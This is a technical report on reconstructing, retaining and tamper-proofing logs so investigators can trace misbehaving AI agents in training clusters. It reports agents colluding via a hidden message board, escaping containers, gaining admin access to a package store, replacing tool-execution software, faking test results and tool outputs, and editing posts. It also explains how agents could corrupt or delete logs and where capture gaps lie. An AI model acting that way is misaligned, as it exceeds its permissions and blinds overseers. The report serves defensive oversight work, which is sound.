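Detectors often performed worse when moved to another machine. Average AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.60 when the researchers trained on one Windows machine and tested on another, and to 0.49 when they trained on Linux and tested on Windows. The paper presents this as a general lack of portability, but on the Linux machine, detectors trained on Windows averaged 0.64, compared with 0.51 for those trained on Linux. The Linux training data were less varied, which may have mattered more than the change of system.

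One computer in the study ran new programs and commands every day. With no attack under way, three of the five detectors flagged more than 23% of benign items on it. KAIROS flagged less than 12%. The researchers had modified it to judge individual objects, so this figure can't be compared with its window results. Orthrus flagged less than 1%, but it also missed nearly everything in the two real attacks. A method that grouped similar processes and treated the common ones as harmless cut the share of benign items NodLink flagged from about 25% to 10%.

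### Scoring a reconstruction

A tool can detect an attack by flagging only one part of it, but a reconstruction has to recover the other steps and leave out unrelated activity. On the CADETS data of Guerra and colleagues, about 88% of the processes that Velox flagged were malicious, but its F1 of 0.007 implies that it found less than 1% of the malicious processes. Those alerts may be enough to start an investigation, but an analyst would still have to find the rest of the malicious processes. *ORTHRUS* (Jiang, Bilot and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "quality of attribution" for the effort that an alert leaves to the analyst.

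*MINOS* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of the same name that reconstructs attacks. It traces backward from a known malicious event, as BackTracker does, but uses language models to decide which events to follow. A planner proposes what the attacker probably did earlier, and another agent turns this into a database query. If the query would return more than 50 events, the planner has to narrow it. One model then argues that a candidate event is malicious, another argues that it is benign, and a third decides.

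Wang and colleagues tested Minos on 14 staged attacks, 11 of them from DARPA data. The attacks contained 24 events on average. The team compared Minos with two older methods and with a single agent that had the same tools.

| Method | Attack events recovered | Share of output belonging to the attack | Events in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoDoze, which looks for rare events | 72% | 14% | 129 |
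| DepImpact, which weighs dependencies | 66% | 24% | 68 |
| Single agent | 40% | 15% | 120 |
| Minos | 92% | 64% | 35 |

In a typical case, Minos recovered 22 of the 24 attack events and added 13 irrelevant ones, which a person could check quickly. In its worst case, it found six of eight attack events and added six irrelevant ones, because it treated the intruder's entry point as found when it was not. Each case took about 21 minutes. Without the debate between the models, precision fell from 64% to 51%.

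These results are good, but each trace had a generous starting point, the last malicious event in the answer key. A real investigator may not know that this event is malicious or that the attack ended there. Minos also relies on a public catalogue of human attack techniques. Without it, recall fell to 78% and precision to 42%. The underlying model may also have been trained on public descriptions of the DARPA attacks. This probably doesn't fully explain the results, since Minos did just as well on three attacks from Aurora, a newer, automatically generated dataset. However, those attacks closely follow the catalogue's usual order.

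### AI investigators without a starting point

*CyberClear* (Chen, Huo and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that gives AI agents the defender's logs and no clue about where to begin. The agent has to produce a graph of the attack with a timeline and the evidence for each step. The benchmark has 450 cases from public datasets of staged attacks, 318 with a single-step attack and 132 with a multi-step attack. The ten hardest cases average 83 log files each.

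Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the reference graphs from the attacker's logs, GPT-4o checked them, and human experts reviewed the result. Another language model, GLM-5.2, compared each answer with the reference and gave it five scores between 0 and 1. The best scores by any system were 0.89 for describing single steps correctly, 0.77 for identifying the steps of a longer attack in any order, 0.65 when order and causation also counted, 0.61 for the exact objects and relationships, and 0.73 for the overall story.

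An agent can give a roughly correct account of an attack while getting the causal links wrong. In one case, a Python program started a command shell, and the shell separately started two small tools. The agent system AgentVerse reported that Python had started one of the tools directly, and that this tool had led to the other. All the programs in that account were real, so a hurried reader would probably have believed it. METR's AI analysts also made basic mistakes that were easy to miss.

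Chen and colleagues designed their own system, CyberProvenance, to catch such errors. It tries the proposed attack steps in an isolated environment and revises those that fail. With GPT-5.6 Terra, it averaged 0.87 on single-stage attacks and 0.73 on multi-stage ones, while a single general-purpose agent scored 0.60 and 0.42. Testing can rule out steps that could not have worked, but a successful trial shows only that a step was possible. Newer models will probably score higher. The scores also partly measure agreement between language models, which may make the same mistakes.

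### How far the results apply to a training cluster

None of these exercises closely resembles the July incident. They involve human-style attacks on ordinary computers, with few attackers and mostly routine background activity. The July incident involved more than a thousand agents whose assigned task was to break into software, and Hugging Face's timeline has roughly 700 times as many actions as an average Minos case.

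Of the test results, detection accuracy probably transfers least well to training infrastructure. An allowlist of known programs would be nearly useless where agents write new ones in every rollout. The results from the computer that changed every day are a better guide to accuracy there than those from the DARPA data. Many sandboxes also last only about as long as one KAIROS window, so the detector would have little history to compare new behaviour with.

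KAIROS's definition of rarity would also work badly on a shared package store. If the store appears in 999 of 1,000 windows, its rarity is ln(1,000 / 1,000) = 0, so KAIROS would never treat the store itself as suspicious. A new message folder would get the maximum rarity, ln(1,000) ≈ 6.9, but so would every new file in every sandbox. If a few suspicious objects appeared in many agents' windows, the queues would combine unrelated runs, much as dependency explosion does.

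A clean baseline may not exist either. KAIROS assumes that no attacker is active while it is being trained, but OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages since May, so a detector trained on June's activity would have treated the message board as normal. The data thief's activity was still rare enough for NodLink to detect, but the activity of hundreds of agents might not be.

Reconstruction is more likely to transfer when investigators already have a suspicious message or command to start from. They can trace it through one sandbox at a time, and the agent's transcript gives them evidence that the DARPA data lacked. It is less clear how well Minos would handle many agents at once. It looks for one attack with one point of entry, and its catalogue of techniques would be little help in detecting agents that leave notes for one another in folder names.

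A lab could test a provenance system directly by planting known messages and rule violations among thousands of ordinary rollouts and asking investigators to find them. Shah and Kathrotia set a small precedent with 240 runs containing planted faults. A useful version would need many agents that influence one another, and investigators who do not know what the testers planted or where.

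## How much data this produces and what can be discarded

Every reconstruction method described so far requires records that still exist when the investigation begins. Host logs usually take up the most space, so they mostly determine how long a lab can afford to keep its records.

### Measured volumes

Lee, Zhang and Xu (2013) logged a server and a client machine for six days in *LogGC*. Dong and colleagues give the sizes of five datasets, and Li and colleagues cite a bank whose 20,000 machines produce about 70 PB of logs a year. The last column of the table below scales each rate to 90 days on 10,000 machines, roughly the size of the Linux fleet that Xiao and colleagues studied.

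| Machines | Source | Data per machine per day | 10,000 machines for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 300 servers and office computers of ten organisations | Dong and colleagues | about 11 MB | 10 TB |
| Five test machines with web servers, databases and a desktop | Dong and colleagues | 0.4 GB | 0.3 PB |
| A moderately busy client | Lee and colleagues | 1.2 GB | 1.1 PB |
| A moderately busy server | Lee and colleagues | 3.2 GB | 2.9 PB |
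| One machine in a DARPA exercise (the Trace dataset) | Dong and colleagues | 5.6 GB | 5.1 PB |
| The bank's machines | Li and colleagues | 9.6 GB | 8.6 PB |

The rates differ by a factor of more than 800, and workload probably explains only part of the difference. The 300 customer machines averaged about one recorded event every eight seconds, too few for a complete record of system calls. Their data came from a commercial product, and such products often filter events before sending them. The published research systems that Dong and colleagues surveyed also vary widely, from 179 MB to 59 GB per machine per day. The security managers they interviewed wanted 15 to 100 MB, although most of those who named a figure treated storage as negotiable.

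### An estimate for a training cluster

Transcripts appear to need far less storage than host records. If the 1,300 transcripts that METR studied averaged 5 million tokens at 4 bytes each, they would take up 26 GB. If 10,000 machines each produced 5 GB of host records a day, 90 days of records would take up 4.5 PB, about 170,000 times as much. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing the transcripts would cost about 50 cents a month, and storing the host records would cost $90,000 a month.

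That comparison is lopsided, because the transcripts come from one incident and the host records from a whole cluster. One unit of DeepSeek's system serves about 3 million sandboxes a day. If each sandbox produced a 100,000-token transcript, 90 days of transcripts would take up 108 TB. At 5 million tokens each, like the runs in the July incident, they would take up 5.4 PB, more than the host records in the estimate.

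The figure for host records is also uncertain, since none of the machines in the table ran thousands of sandboxes. DeepSeek's unit has only about 160 machines, each running roughly 2,400 sandboxes at its peak. Each host would produce about 27 GB a day if every sandbox generated as little data as one of the customer machines, or 2.9 TB if every sandbox generated as much as Lee and colleagues' client. Over 90 days at its peak, the unit would produce between 0.4 and 41 PB. A lab should measure a few of its own hosts for a week before it sets a retention period.

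The records that link the others are much smaller. A scheduler history with 500 bytes for each of 3 million sandboxes grows by 1.5 GB a day, or about 550 GB a year. Storing a full year of it would cost $11 a month at the assumed price. Without it, an investigator may be unable to link a host event or an entry in the package store's log to a rollout. It therefore makes sense to keep the scheduler history, the token register, the store's access log and the transcripts in full, and look for savings among the host events.

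Transcripts can still grow unnecessarily if the harness saves the whole prompt with every model call. In a run with 5,000 calls and an average prompt of 100,000 tokens, the saved prompts would contain 500 million tokens and take up 2 GB, although the run's 5 million distinct tokens need only 20 MB. The harness can avoid this without losing anything by storing each piece of text once, along with a list of the pieces in each prompt.

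### Removing the history of things that no longer exist

LogGC, the system that Lee and colleagues built, borrows an idea from memory management, where a program reclaims memory that nothing refers to any more. Its basic procedure has five steps:

1. List the processes and files that exist now.
2. Read the log from the newest event to the oldest.
3. If an event changed a listed file or started a listed process, keep the event and add the process that caused it to the list.
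4. If a listed process took in data through an event, keep the event and add the source of the data to the list.
5. Drop all other events.

This is essentially King and Chen's backward trace, but it starts from everything that still exists instead of one suspicious file. For example, suppose a program called fetch downloads data to data.csv. A second program, test, reads data.csv, writes result.txt, then reads manual.txt and deletes data.csv. Both programs then end. The procedure drops the deletion and the reading of manual.txt because neither affected anything that still exists. It keeps the history of data.csv, although the file is gone, because result.txt depends on it.

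A forward trace also has to find damage, such as deleted files. LogGC therefore keeps the record of a deletion, and of whatever the deleting process had read before it, unless no other process ever used the file. Two programs used data.csv, so this rule restores both dropped events. On five users' machines, about 70% of the files that programs accessed were later deleted, and 80% of those had been used by only one process.

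Lee and colleagues then added further steps and measured how many log entries remained:

| Step added | Left on user machines | Left on a web server with a database |
|---|---|---|
| Basic procedure | 86% | 99.99% |
| Splitting long-running programs into units, as in BEEP | 40% | 98% |
| Dropping deletions of temporary files | 24% | 96% |
| Dropping events that an application's own log also records | 9% | 90% |
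| Splitting database files into individual records | 7% | 3% |

The final figures correspond to reductions of 14-fold for users and 37-fold for the server. Almost all of the server's saving came from the last step, which required the researchers to modify the database program in 15 places. Nobody can make such changes in advance to programs that agents write during a rollout. The basic procedure did better for two users who mostly ran short programs, removing 36% and 39% of their entries. Those percentages are probably a more realistic guide to what a lab could save on agents' own scripts.

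Lee and colleagues tested whether the reduced logs were still useful by comparing traces from full and reduced logs of eight staged attacks. The reduced logs held between 3% and 31% of the original entries, or 14% overall. Most traces were identical between the two versions. In the two attacks involving a database, the reduced logs gave more precise traces, with 47 nodes instead of 326 in one case. However, the researchers chose the attacks themselves, and every trace began from an event they already knew was part of the attack.

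LogGC would discard important evidence about agents because it assumes that text printed to the screen has no later effects. An agent's printed output goes back into its conversation and influences its next command. If an agent printed a file of passwords and later used one, the reduced log might not show that it had read the file. When a sandbox ends, all its files and processes disappear, so LogGC could also remove nearly everything that had no effect outside the sandbox, including failed escape attempts. A lab could avoid both losses by treating every tool result as something that still exists, but LogGC would then remove less of the log.

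Relying on an application's own log is risky too. Agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's package store, so the kernel's record of requests to the store might have been the only independent check on the store's log.

### Merging events and files

Other methods remove repetition. Li and colleagues describe one called causality-preserving reduction, which Xu and colleagues proposed in 2016. It merges repeated reads or writes between the same two objects if nothing else reads or writes the destination in between. Suppose test writes to result.txt three times, clean reads the file, and test writes to it twice more. The method merges the first three writes into one record and the last two into another, and keeps the read, so six events become three. The graph still shows that clean could have received data only from the first three writes.

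The method preserves every connection in the graph but loses the number of repetitions, which can matter in an investigation. The script on Hugging Face's machines that checked for commands every five seconds did so 17,280 times a day. The regular timing of these checks is good evidence of automated control, but the method could merge an uneventful night of them into a single record. A lab could keep the count and the first and last times with each merged record, which would preserve the average interval while adding little data.

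Hossain and colleagues go further with dependence-preserving reduction, which drops an event if backward and forward traces would reach the same objects without it. If a program called report reads result.txt, it already depends indirectly on data.csv. If it then reads data.csv directly, and that file hasn't changed, the second read adds nothing to either trace and can be dropped. A stricter version preserves the dependencies between all objects, and a looser one preserves only those on original sources such as network connections. Li and colleagues note that both versions require much more computation than merging repeated events, because they have to consider the whole graph.

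The lost detail could matter when agents share information. An investigator may need to know whether an agent read a note itself or learned its contents from another agent's summary. Both histories can lead back to the same note, and the reduced graph might not distinguish them.

NodeMerge, by Tang and colleagues, reduces the log entries for files that programs load each time they start. It finds groups of files that programs usually read together and replaces each group with a single node. If a program reads the same 200 library files in each of 1,000 sandboxes, the full log has 200,000 reads, but the reduced one needs only a list of the 200 files and 1,000 references to it. This could work well on a cluster where millions of short-lived sandboxes start from a few standard images. It would help less with the agents' own work. On a real machine in Xiao and colleagues' study, about 20% of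 processes produced only activity that did not appear in earlier logs, so for those processes there would be no familiar group to replace.

Li and colleagues write that merging events usually saves more than LogGC and NodeMerge do, because a graph has far more events than objects. LogGC achieved a 37-fold reduction, but only with modified programs. Its basic procedure alone saved almost nothing on the server.

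| Method | What it preserves | A question it can make unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| LogGC | The history of surviving objects and of lasting damage | What did the agent try that had no lasting effect? |
| Causality-preserving reduction | Every connection, with repetitions merged | How often did this happen, and at what intervals? |
| Dependence-preserving reduction | Which objects could have affected which | Did the agent read the file directly or get its content from elsewhere? |
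| NodeMerge | The group of files a program loads | When did the program read each file in the group? |

A lab can also save space by encoding the graph more compactly instead of removing parts of it. *DEHYDRATOR* (2025) distinguishes these two approaches and warns that removal can lead to missed attacks. *LESS* (2024) uses encoding. It separates the structure of the graph from details such as names and times, then stores the structure using a trained prediction model and the details in a tree that avoids repetition. Investigators can recover all the original information and query it almost in real time. Encoding seems the better choice for recent records, because a lab does not yet know what it will need to ask about them.

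None of these methods reduces the overhead of capturing events. If a central server does the reduction, each machine must also send its full log there first.

### What different retention periods would have preserved

The earliest write to the package store that OpenAI describes was on 8 May, 72 days before the 19 July alert that started its investigation. The table below assumes that a lab automatically deletes records after a fixed period. The third column also assumes that nobody stops the deletion before the last day of METR's final visit.

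| Retention period | Oldest record on 19 July | Oldest record on 16 August | Host records at 5 GB per machine per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 19 June | 17 July | 1.5 PB |
| 90 days | 20 April | 18 May | 4.5 PB |
| 365 days | 19 July 2025 | 16 August 2025 | 18.3 PB |

With 30 days of records, investigators on 19 July could have studied the attack on Hugging Face and the events of late June, but not the first message on 12 May or the first internet access through the store on 26 May. They would have seen an established message board with no record of how it began. By 16 August, they would also have lost the records of the attack.

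On 19 July, a 90-day retention period would still have covered the 8 May write, with 18 days to spare. But unless someone had stopped the deletion, the lab would have lost the records of both that write and the first message before METR's final visit began on 15 August. The minimum retention period is therefore the dwell time plus the time it takes to recognize that the problem is serious and stop deletion. Investigators also need some records from before the first bad event to see what normal activity looked like.

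Anthropic's January incident is a stronger reason to keep records for a full year. It went unnoticed until August, so even 90 days of records would have fallen far short. Human intruders also stay hidden for a long time, with Li and colleagues citing an average of 188 days for advanced persistent threats. Covering that period would take 9.4 PB of host records at the rate assumed above. However, privacy law may limit how long a lab can keep some of the data.

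A long retention period does not protect records that exist only on the affected machines. OpenAI notes that rebuilding the package store in early July cleared the message board as a side effect, so only the preserved storage still holds the old board. After the 19 July alert, OpenAI wiped and reinstalled the compromised machines and began rebuilding the whole cluster, including its storage. This was necessary to remove the agents' access, but it would also have destroyed any logs not copied elsewhere.

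### Keeping more after an alert

Keeping only the records that look suspicious takes less storage. *Retrofitting Applications with Provenance-Based Security Monitoring* (2016) tested this on a web shop by discarding the records of requests that appeared harmless. After six minutes, the system had stored 3.9 MB, 75% less than before. This works if the defender knows what an attack looks like, but a security filter would probably have discarded the first message on OpenAI's board as harmless.

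Alerts are more useful for deciding when to stop deleting records. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the message board. If the company had kept only 30 days of records, stopping deletion then would have preserved everything from 26 April onwards, including the first message. Waiting for the 27 June alert would have preserved records only from 28 May, two days after agents first reached the internet through the store. Keeping 30 days of records and stopping deletion promptly would therefore have preserved almost as much as keeping 90 days and not deciding until July.

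Stopping deletion after every automatic alarm would defeat the purpose. Suppose each alarm preserves the previous 30 days of records from one machine, and each machine raises *a* alarms a day at random. The share of all records that the lab ends up keeping is

1 − e^(−30*a*).

The managers Dong and colleagues interviewed wanted between 0.001 and 0.1 alarms per machine per day. If every alarm stopped deletion, the lab would keep about 3% of its records at the lower rate and 95% at the higher rate. HOLMES, a rule-based detector, raised 12.1 alarms per machine per day on the customer data, so the lab would keep almost all of them. A person should therefore confirm an alarm before it stops deletion.

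The decision to preserve records also has to cover enough of the cluster. If staff had preserved only OpenAI's first selection of transcripts, which missed about 70% of the relevant activity, METR could not have retrieved the others later. After an alert about a shared service, it is safer to preserve the records of every run that used it.

A lab could combine these approaches by keeping host records in full for two weeks and in reduced form for the rest of the year. With 10,000 machines at 5 GB a day, two weeks of full records take up 0.7 PB. If reduction shrinks the older records sevenfold, as it did overall in Lee and colleagues' attack tests, they take up another 2.5 PB. The year's total of 3.2 PB is less than the 4.5 PB needed to keep 90 days in full. But nobody has published a sevenfold reduction on sandbox hosts, and the lab may need more than two weeks to notice that something is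 wrong. The older records would also be the least useful for answering the questions in the table of methods above.

### The cost of searching

Storing logs often costs less than analysing them. METR spent about $400,000 in API credits analysing a set of transcripts that, on the assumptions above, would cost less than a dollar a month to store. AI Builders Digest (2026), a newsletter, reports that the web-hosting company Vercel processed nearly a petabyte of logs while investigating a breach. *A Comprehensive Survey on the State-of-the-art Data Provenance Approaches for Security Enforcement* (2021) points out that redundant records slow tracing and make storage more expensive, so reducing logs can help with both.

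Memory can run out before disk space does. Li and colleagues explain that existing graph databases must load the whole graph into memory to query it, which could mean terabytes for a long attack. One manager told Dong and colleagues about a trial for a customer with 1,200 machines. The system needed 800 MB of memory for each machine, and the server ran out of memory after 40 machines. Relational databases can keep most of the data on disk, which makes them more practical for large collections.

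Reducing the logs also takes computing power. LogGC processes about 3 GB of logs in two minutes on a desktop computer. At that speed, a cluster that produces 50 TB a day would need about 23 such computers running continuously.

Knowing where to look does the most to reduce how much data an investigator has to read. Reading all 4.5 PB at an assumed 100 GB per second would take 12.5 hours for each search. With the scheduler's history, an investigator who wants to know what rollout 9310 did can read only one machine's records from the 17 minutes when the rollout's sandbox existed. At 5 GB a day, that is about 60 MB of host records.

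## Protecting the records from the agents they describe

Keeping records for a year is of little use if the agents they describe can change them in the meantime. Tampering is only part of the problem, though. The record of an event can fail an investigator in four ways:

1. The logger never captures the event.
2. The logger captures something that did not happen.
3. Somebody alters a true record later.
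4. Somebody deletes the record.

Suppose rollout 4127 uploads its note to the package store. In the first case, the logger writes no entry, perhaps because it was overloaded. In the second, the entry names a harmless file because an agent has interfered with the logger. In the third, an agent changes the rollout number in the entry to 9310 the next day. In the fourth, an agent deletes the entry.

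Research on secure logging mostly deals with the last two failures, which are common among human intruders. *CUSTOS* (Paccagnella, Datta et al., 2020) cites reports that 72% of incident responders have encountered tampered logs. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) gives 72% as the share of investigations with tampered logs, a much stronger claim.

Missing events may be just as serious. In *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability*, Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) collected 164 published attacks on the Linux kernel and checked which of their system calls seven sets of logging rules would record. The rules came from security standards, a Microsoft product and academic papers. The best set recorded only 15.4% of the calls in an average attack, and five of the seven recorded nothing for more than 40% of the attacks. Administrators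 choose narrow rules because complete logging is slow. When the researchers had auditd record every call, its overhead on one program reached 261%.

### Keys that change after every entry

A tamper-evident log lets a reader detect later changes, while a tamper-resistant log makes them hard to carry out. The simplest tamper-evident design is the hash chain that SNooPy uses, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before. On its own, the chain does not stop an agent that controls the logging machine, because the agent can alter an old entry and recompute every hash after it. SNooPy avoids this by giving signed hashes to other machines. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, solve the problem with a secret key that changes after every entry.

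The logging machine starts with a key *A*₀, which it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. To write entry *k*, it does the following:

1. It encrypts the data with a key derived from *A*ₖ and the entry's type *W*ₖ, which gives *C*ₖ.
2. It extends the hash chain: *Y*ₖ = *H*(*Y*ₖ₋₁, *C*ₖ, *W*ₖ).
3. It computes a tag, *Z*ₖ = MAC(*A*ₖ, *Y*ₖ). A MAC, or message authentication code, is a short code that only someone with the key can compute.
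4. It replaces the key with *A*ₖ₊₁ = *H*("Increment Hash", *A*ₖ) and erases *A*ₖ.

The hash function *H* works in only one direction, so nobody can calculate *A*ₖ from *A*ₖ₊₁. Suppose an agent takes over the machine just after entry 1,000 and finds the key *A*₁₀₀₁ in memory. To alter entry 950, it would need *A*₉₅₀ to make a new tag and the next 50 keys to repair the tags that follow, but those keys are no longer on the machine. The trusted machine still has *A*₀ and can hash forward to any key it needs, so it would detect the change.

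The agent could also cut the log off after entry 949 and pretend that logging ended there. Schneier and Kelsey guard against this by requiring a special closing entry. The agent cannot write a valid closing entry at position 950 without *A*₉₅₀. But if it gets in before the machine has replaced the key for entry 1,000, that last entry is unprotected.

*Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001) treats the idea more generally. A generator turns its secret state into a key and a new state, (*K*ₖ, *S*ₖ₊₁) = *G*(*S*ₖ), and then erases the old state. The scheme is forward-secure if stealing the current state does not help anyone work out the earlier keys.

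Later systems save time and space by keeping one running tag for the whole log. They can store old tags now and then to help an auditor find roughly where a change occurred. But an intruder who can read these tags may be able to pass off a shortened log as complete. To prevent this, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues encrypt the stored tags (*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, 2025).

Forward-secure keys make alteration and deletion detectable, but only for entries written before the takeover. Schneier and Kelsey point out that the intruder controls what the machine writes after that. They also acknowledge that their method is unnecessary if a fast, reliable connection to a trusted machine is always available, because the logger can then send each entry there immediately. Most training clusters probably have such a connection, so forward-secure keys would mainly protect entries not yet sent.

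A failed check does not prove tampering either. Ahmad and colleagues note that an ordinary crash can destroy tags held in memory and cause a false alarm. In several earlier systems, losing one entry also prevents a reader from checking any later entries. *Sealing the Window*, by Mishra and Sekar, presents WinSeal, which derives each key from the entry's sequence number, so a reader can skip a missing entry and still check the later ones.

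### Finding one record among a billion

A hash chain is slow to check because a reader who wants to confirm that an early entry belongs to the chain has to work through every entry after it. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) instead uses a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left.

transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* has an example with four records, whose hashes are A, B, D and F. C is the hash of A and B together, and G is the hash of D and F. H, the hash of C and G, is called the root. To prove that record 3 is in the log, the log's operator supplies F and C. The reader hashes record 3 to get D, combines D with F to get G, and combines C with G. If the result equals the root that the operator signed, record 3 is in the log unchanged.

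The proof needs two hashes for four records, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion, a log of a billion records needs 30 hashes. At 32 bytes each, the proof takes up

30 × 32 = 960 bytes.

With a hash chain, the reader might need the hashes of nearly all of the billion entries, or 32 GB. Crosby and Wallach report that their prototype's proof for a log of 80 million events was 3 KB, compared with 800 MB for a hash chain.

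The prototype added 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 if other hardware computed the signatures. Both rates are too slow for logging every system call, since a single machine can make hundreds of thousands a second. They are fast enough for a scheduler's history, since 3 million sandboxes a day is about 35 a second. For host logs, each machine could add one hash per minute covering everything it recorded in that minute. With 10,000 machines, that is about 170 entries a second.

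Crosby and Wallach also describe a way to prove that a search result is complete. The logger labels each event as it arrives, and the tree combines the labels along with the hashes, so an operator who leaves out a matching event cannot produce a valid proof. If OpenAI had labelled every run that wrote to the package store, METR could have asked for all of them and checked that none were missing. The operator can use the same technique to delete old events under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else, which may make it easier to protect a log while meeting duties to erase data.

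### Why a log needs outside witnesses

A signed root is weaker evidence if only one reader has seen it. Suppose an operator, or an agent with the operator's privileges, keeps two versions of the package store's log. The security team sees the version with entry 88,101, which records rollout 4127 creating its folder, while outside investigators see the version without it. Each version is consistent with its own signed root, so both groups receive valid proofs and neither can detect the deception alone.

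Readers can detect conflicting versions of a log by comparing roots. Crosby and Wallach's second kind of proof connects an older root to a newer one. The operator supplies enough hashes for the reader to recompute both roots from the same pieces, which is possible only if the newer log contains everything in the older one, unchanged. An operator cannot produce this proof for two conflicting versions. The design therefore requires whoever adds an event to pass the new signed root to outside auditors immediately. The auditors exchange roots and demand proofs, and at least one of them has to be honest. Publishing each root where everyone can see it would also work.

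Certificate Transparency applies these ideas on the public web. Certificates establish the identity of websites, and the organisations that issue them enter them in public logs, where a website's owner can look for certificates they never requested. Google's description of such logs distinguishes checks that every reader can run with few resources from full audits, which require downloading all the data. Google expects only a few dedicated auditors to carry out full audits.

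An AI lab could send the root of its log to an outside organisation every hour. The roots would take up 768 bytes a day, plus signatures, and would not disclose the records. If OpenAI had done this from May, METR could have checked in August whether the transcripts it received had changed since the day OpenAI logged them. But it could not have detected transcripts that never entered the log.

### The gap before a record is safe

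A logger takes some time to protect an entry after the event occurs. Most loggers collect entries in memory and send them in batches, because small messages are inefficient. On the storage connections that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 1 MB blocks achieved up to 78 times the throughput of 512-byte blocks. An intruder who gains full control before a batch is protected may be able to remove the evidence of the takeover.

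Mishra and Sekar measured this gap for several loggers. On busy machines, it was between 1 and 10 seconds for auditd and Sysdig, and close to 100 milliseconds for eAudit. On a nearly idle machine, eAudit's average gap grew to about 10 seconds, because entries could wait for an idle processor core to send them. WinSeal, which builds on eAudit, lets active cores send entries for idle ones. This reduced the gap to between 0.7 and 5 milliseconds.

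Published views differ on how short the gap between an event and the protection of its log entry must be. Ahmad, Lee and Peinado built HardLog, which limits the gap to 15 milliseconds. They considered this safe because the best attack on logs known at the time needed hundreds of milliseconds. Gandhi and colleagues, including all three of them, later called 15 milliseconds a long time on a modern computer. Their system, OmniLog, closes the gap by making each event wait until its entry is protected.

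### What protection costs

Custos, a system by Paccagnella and colleagues, passes each log entry to an enclave, a protected area of the processor that even the operating system cannot read. The enclave adds the entry to a running hash and signs the result only when somebody asks for an audit, so it can handle more than a million events a second. Machines audit one another at random intervals. An intruder must either leave the log intact or erase it, and the next audit would probably reveal the erasure.

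HardLog instead sends log entries to a separate device, where the monitored machine can add entries but can't change existing ones. For frequent events such as reading a file, the machine keeps running while the entry is being sent. Before it starts a new program or changes permissions, it waits until everything logged so far has reached the device.

Zhao and colleagues' Nitro signs entries inside the kernel using eBPF, with separate keys for each processor core.

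| System | Where the protection comes from | Reported cost | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custos | An enclave and audits by other machines | 2–7% more running time than unprotected logging, 3% more network traffic | Entries can still be deleted, but an audit detects it |
| HardLog | A separate device that only accepts additions | 6.3% average slowdown | Up to 15 milliseconds of ordinary events |
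| OmniLog | Software with more privileges than the operating system | 3.2–3.6% average slowdown | Nothing recorded before the takeover |
| Nitro | Signatures computed in the kernel | Between a tenth and half of other systems' overhead on ordinary programs | Entries can still be deleted; overload lost up to 2.2% of log data |
| WinSeal | A remote server, with optional signatures | 9.5% overhead, or 15% with signatures | Up to about 5 milliseconds in typical conditions |

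These percentages are not comparable. The Custos figure excludes the overhead of the underlying logging, and WinSeal's tests used programs that make unusually many system calls. Overhead also depends heavily on load. Two earlier signing systems, KennyLoggings and QuickLog2, had reported overheads of around 10%, but in one of the original tests the program produced only about 4,000 events a second. Mishra and Sekar found that under much heavier loads, the two systems made programs take at least six times as long on one core and roughly thirty times as long on eight.

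In stress tests by Zhao and colleagues, QuickLog2 lost between 31% and 98% of its log data. When the researchers added their own signing method to eAudit, its losses rose from at most 5% to between 10% and 52%. They conclude that designers have to develop signing and logging together. However, Mishra and Sekar added signatures to eAudit with only 5.5% extra overhead by computing them in parallel across cores. How a system computes its signatures therefore probably matters more than whether they were part of the original design.

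None of these tests ran on sandbox hosts, where HardLog's overhead may increase the most. Its overhead is low only when programs rarely start, but one command from an agent can start dozens of processes, and the machine would have to wait for the device each time.

### True copies of false observations

The defences differ in which of the four failures they address:

| Defence | Missing event | False event | Later change | Deletion |
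|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broader logging rules and a logger that keeps up | Less likely | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Hash chain with changing keys | No effect | No effect | Detected | Detected |
| Merkle log with outside witnesses | No effect | No effect | Detected, even if the operator did it | Detected, even if the operator did it |
| Device or server that only accepts additions | No effect | No effect | Prevented once the entry arrives | Prevented once the entry arrives |
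| Capture point beyond the agent's reach | Less likely | Less likely | Harder | Harder |
| Comparison with an independent record | Sometimes detected | Sometimes detected | Sometimes detected | Sometimes detected |

Cryptography cannot show that a logged event is true. A valid signature establishes only that the holder of a key signed certain bytes and that nobody has changed them since. If an altered test program falsely prints "all tests passed", the logger signs that text and the signature is valid. The falsified tool outputs from July would have passed a signature check for the same reason.

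Attestation, an option in Kuehlewind and Birkholz's draft, provides evidence about the software and the machine that produced a record. An investigator can then rule out a fake logger, but a genuine logger will still record any false output it receives.

Even so, a log that nobody can change makes lying harder, because an agent that has logged a false account cannot quietly revise it when contrary evidence appears. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious client can insert garbage, but their design keeps that garbage in the log. A log of this kind would have kept both versions of the GitHub posts that an agent edited during the UK AI Security Institute's incident.

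### What an agent would have to control

To reduce the number of false and missing events, a lab can move the capture point further from the agent.

| Capture point | What an agent must control to corrupt the record | What the logger there cannot observe well |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the sandbox | Only its own sandbox, where it may already have the highest privileges | Anything the agent chooses to hide |
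| On the host | The host's kernel, or the account that runs the logger | The agent's purpose, and system calls inside a virtual machine |
| In the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines | The hypervisor, or the account that manages it | The meaning of activity inside, unless the inner operating system is honest |
| On separate network hardware | The device, or the account that manages it | Local activity and the content of encrypted traffic |

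Some of the agents in July understood the point in the first row. METR found that they recognised the logs in their own containers were "not source of truth".

The setup in the second row is less secure than it looks. An agent that shares a kernel with the host only has to defeat that kernel to reach the logger, whereas a small virtual machine adds a second barrier. METR found that agents had broken out of their containers and replaced a part of the system that executes tool calls, but the steps they took to set this up were visible in their transcripts. An agent usually has to do something observable before it can corrupt an outside logger, so the entries just before a takeover are especially valuable. A logger with a gap of several seconds could lose them.

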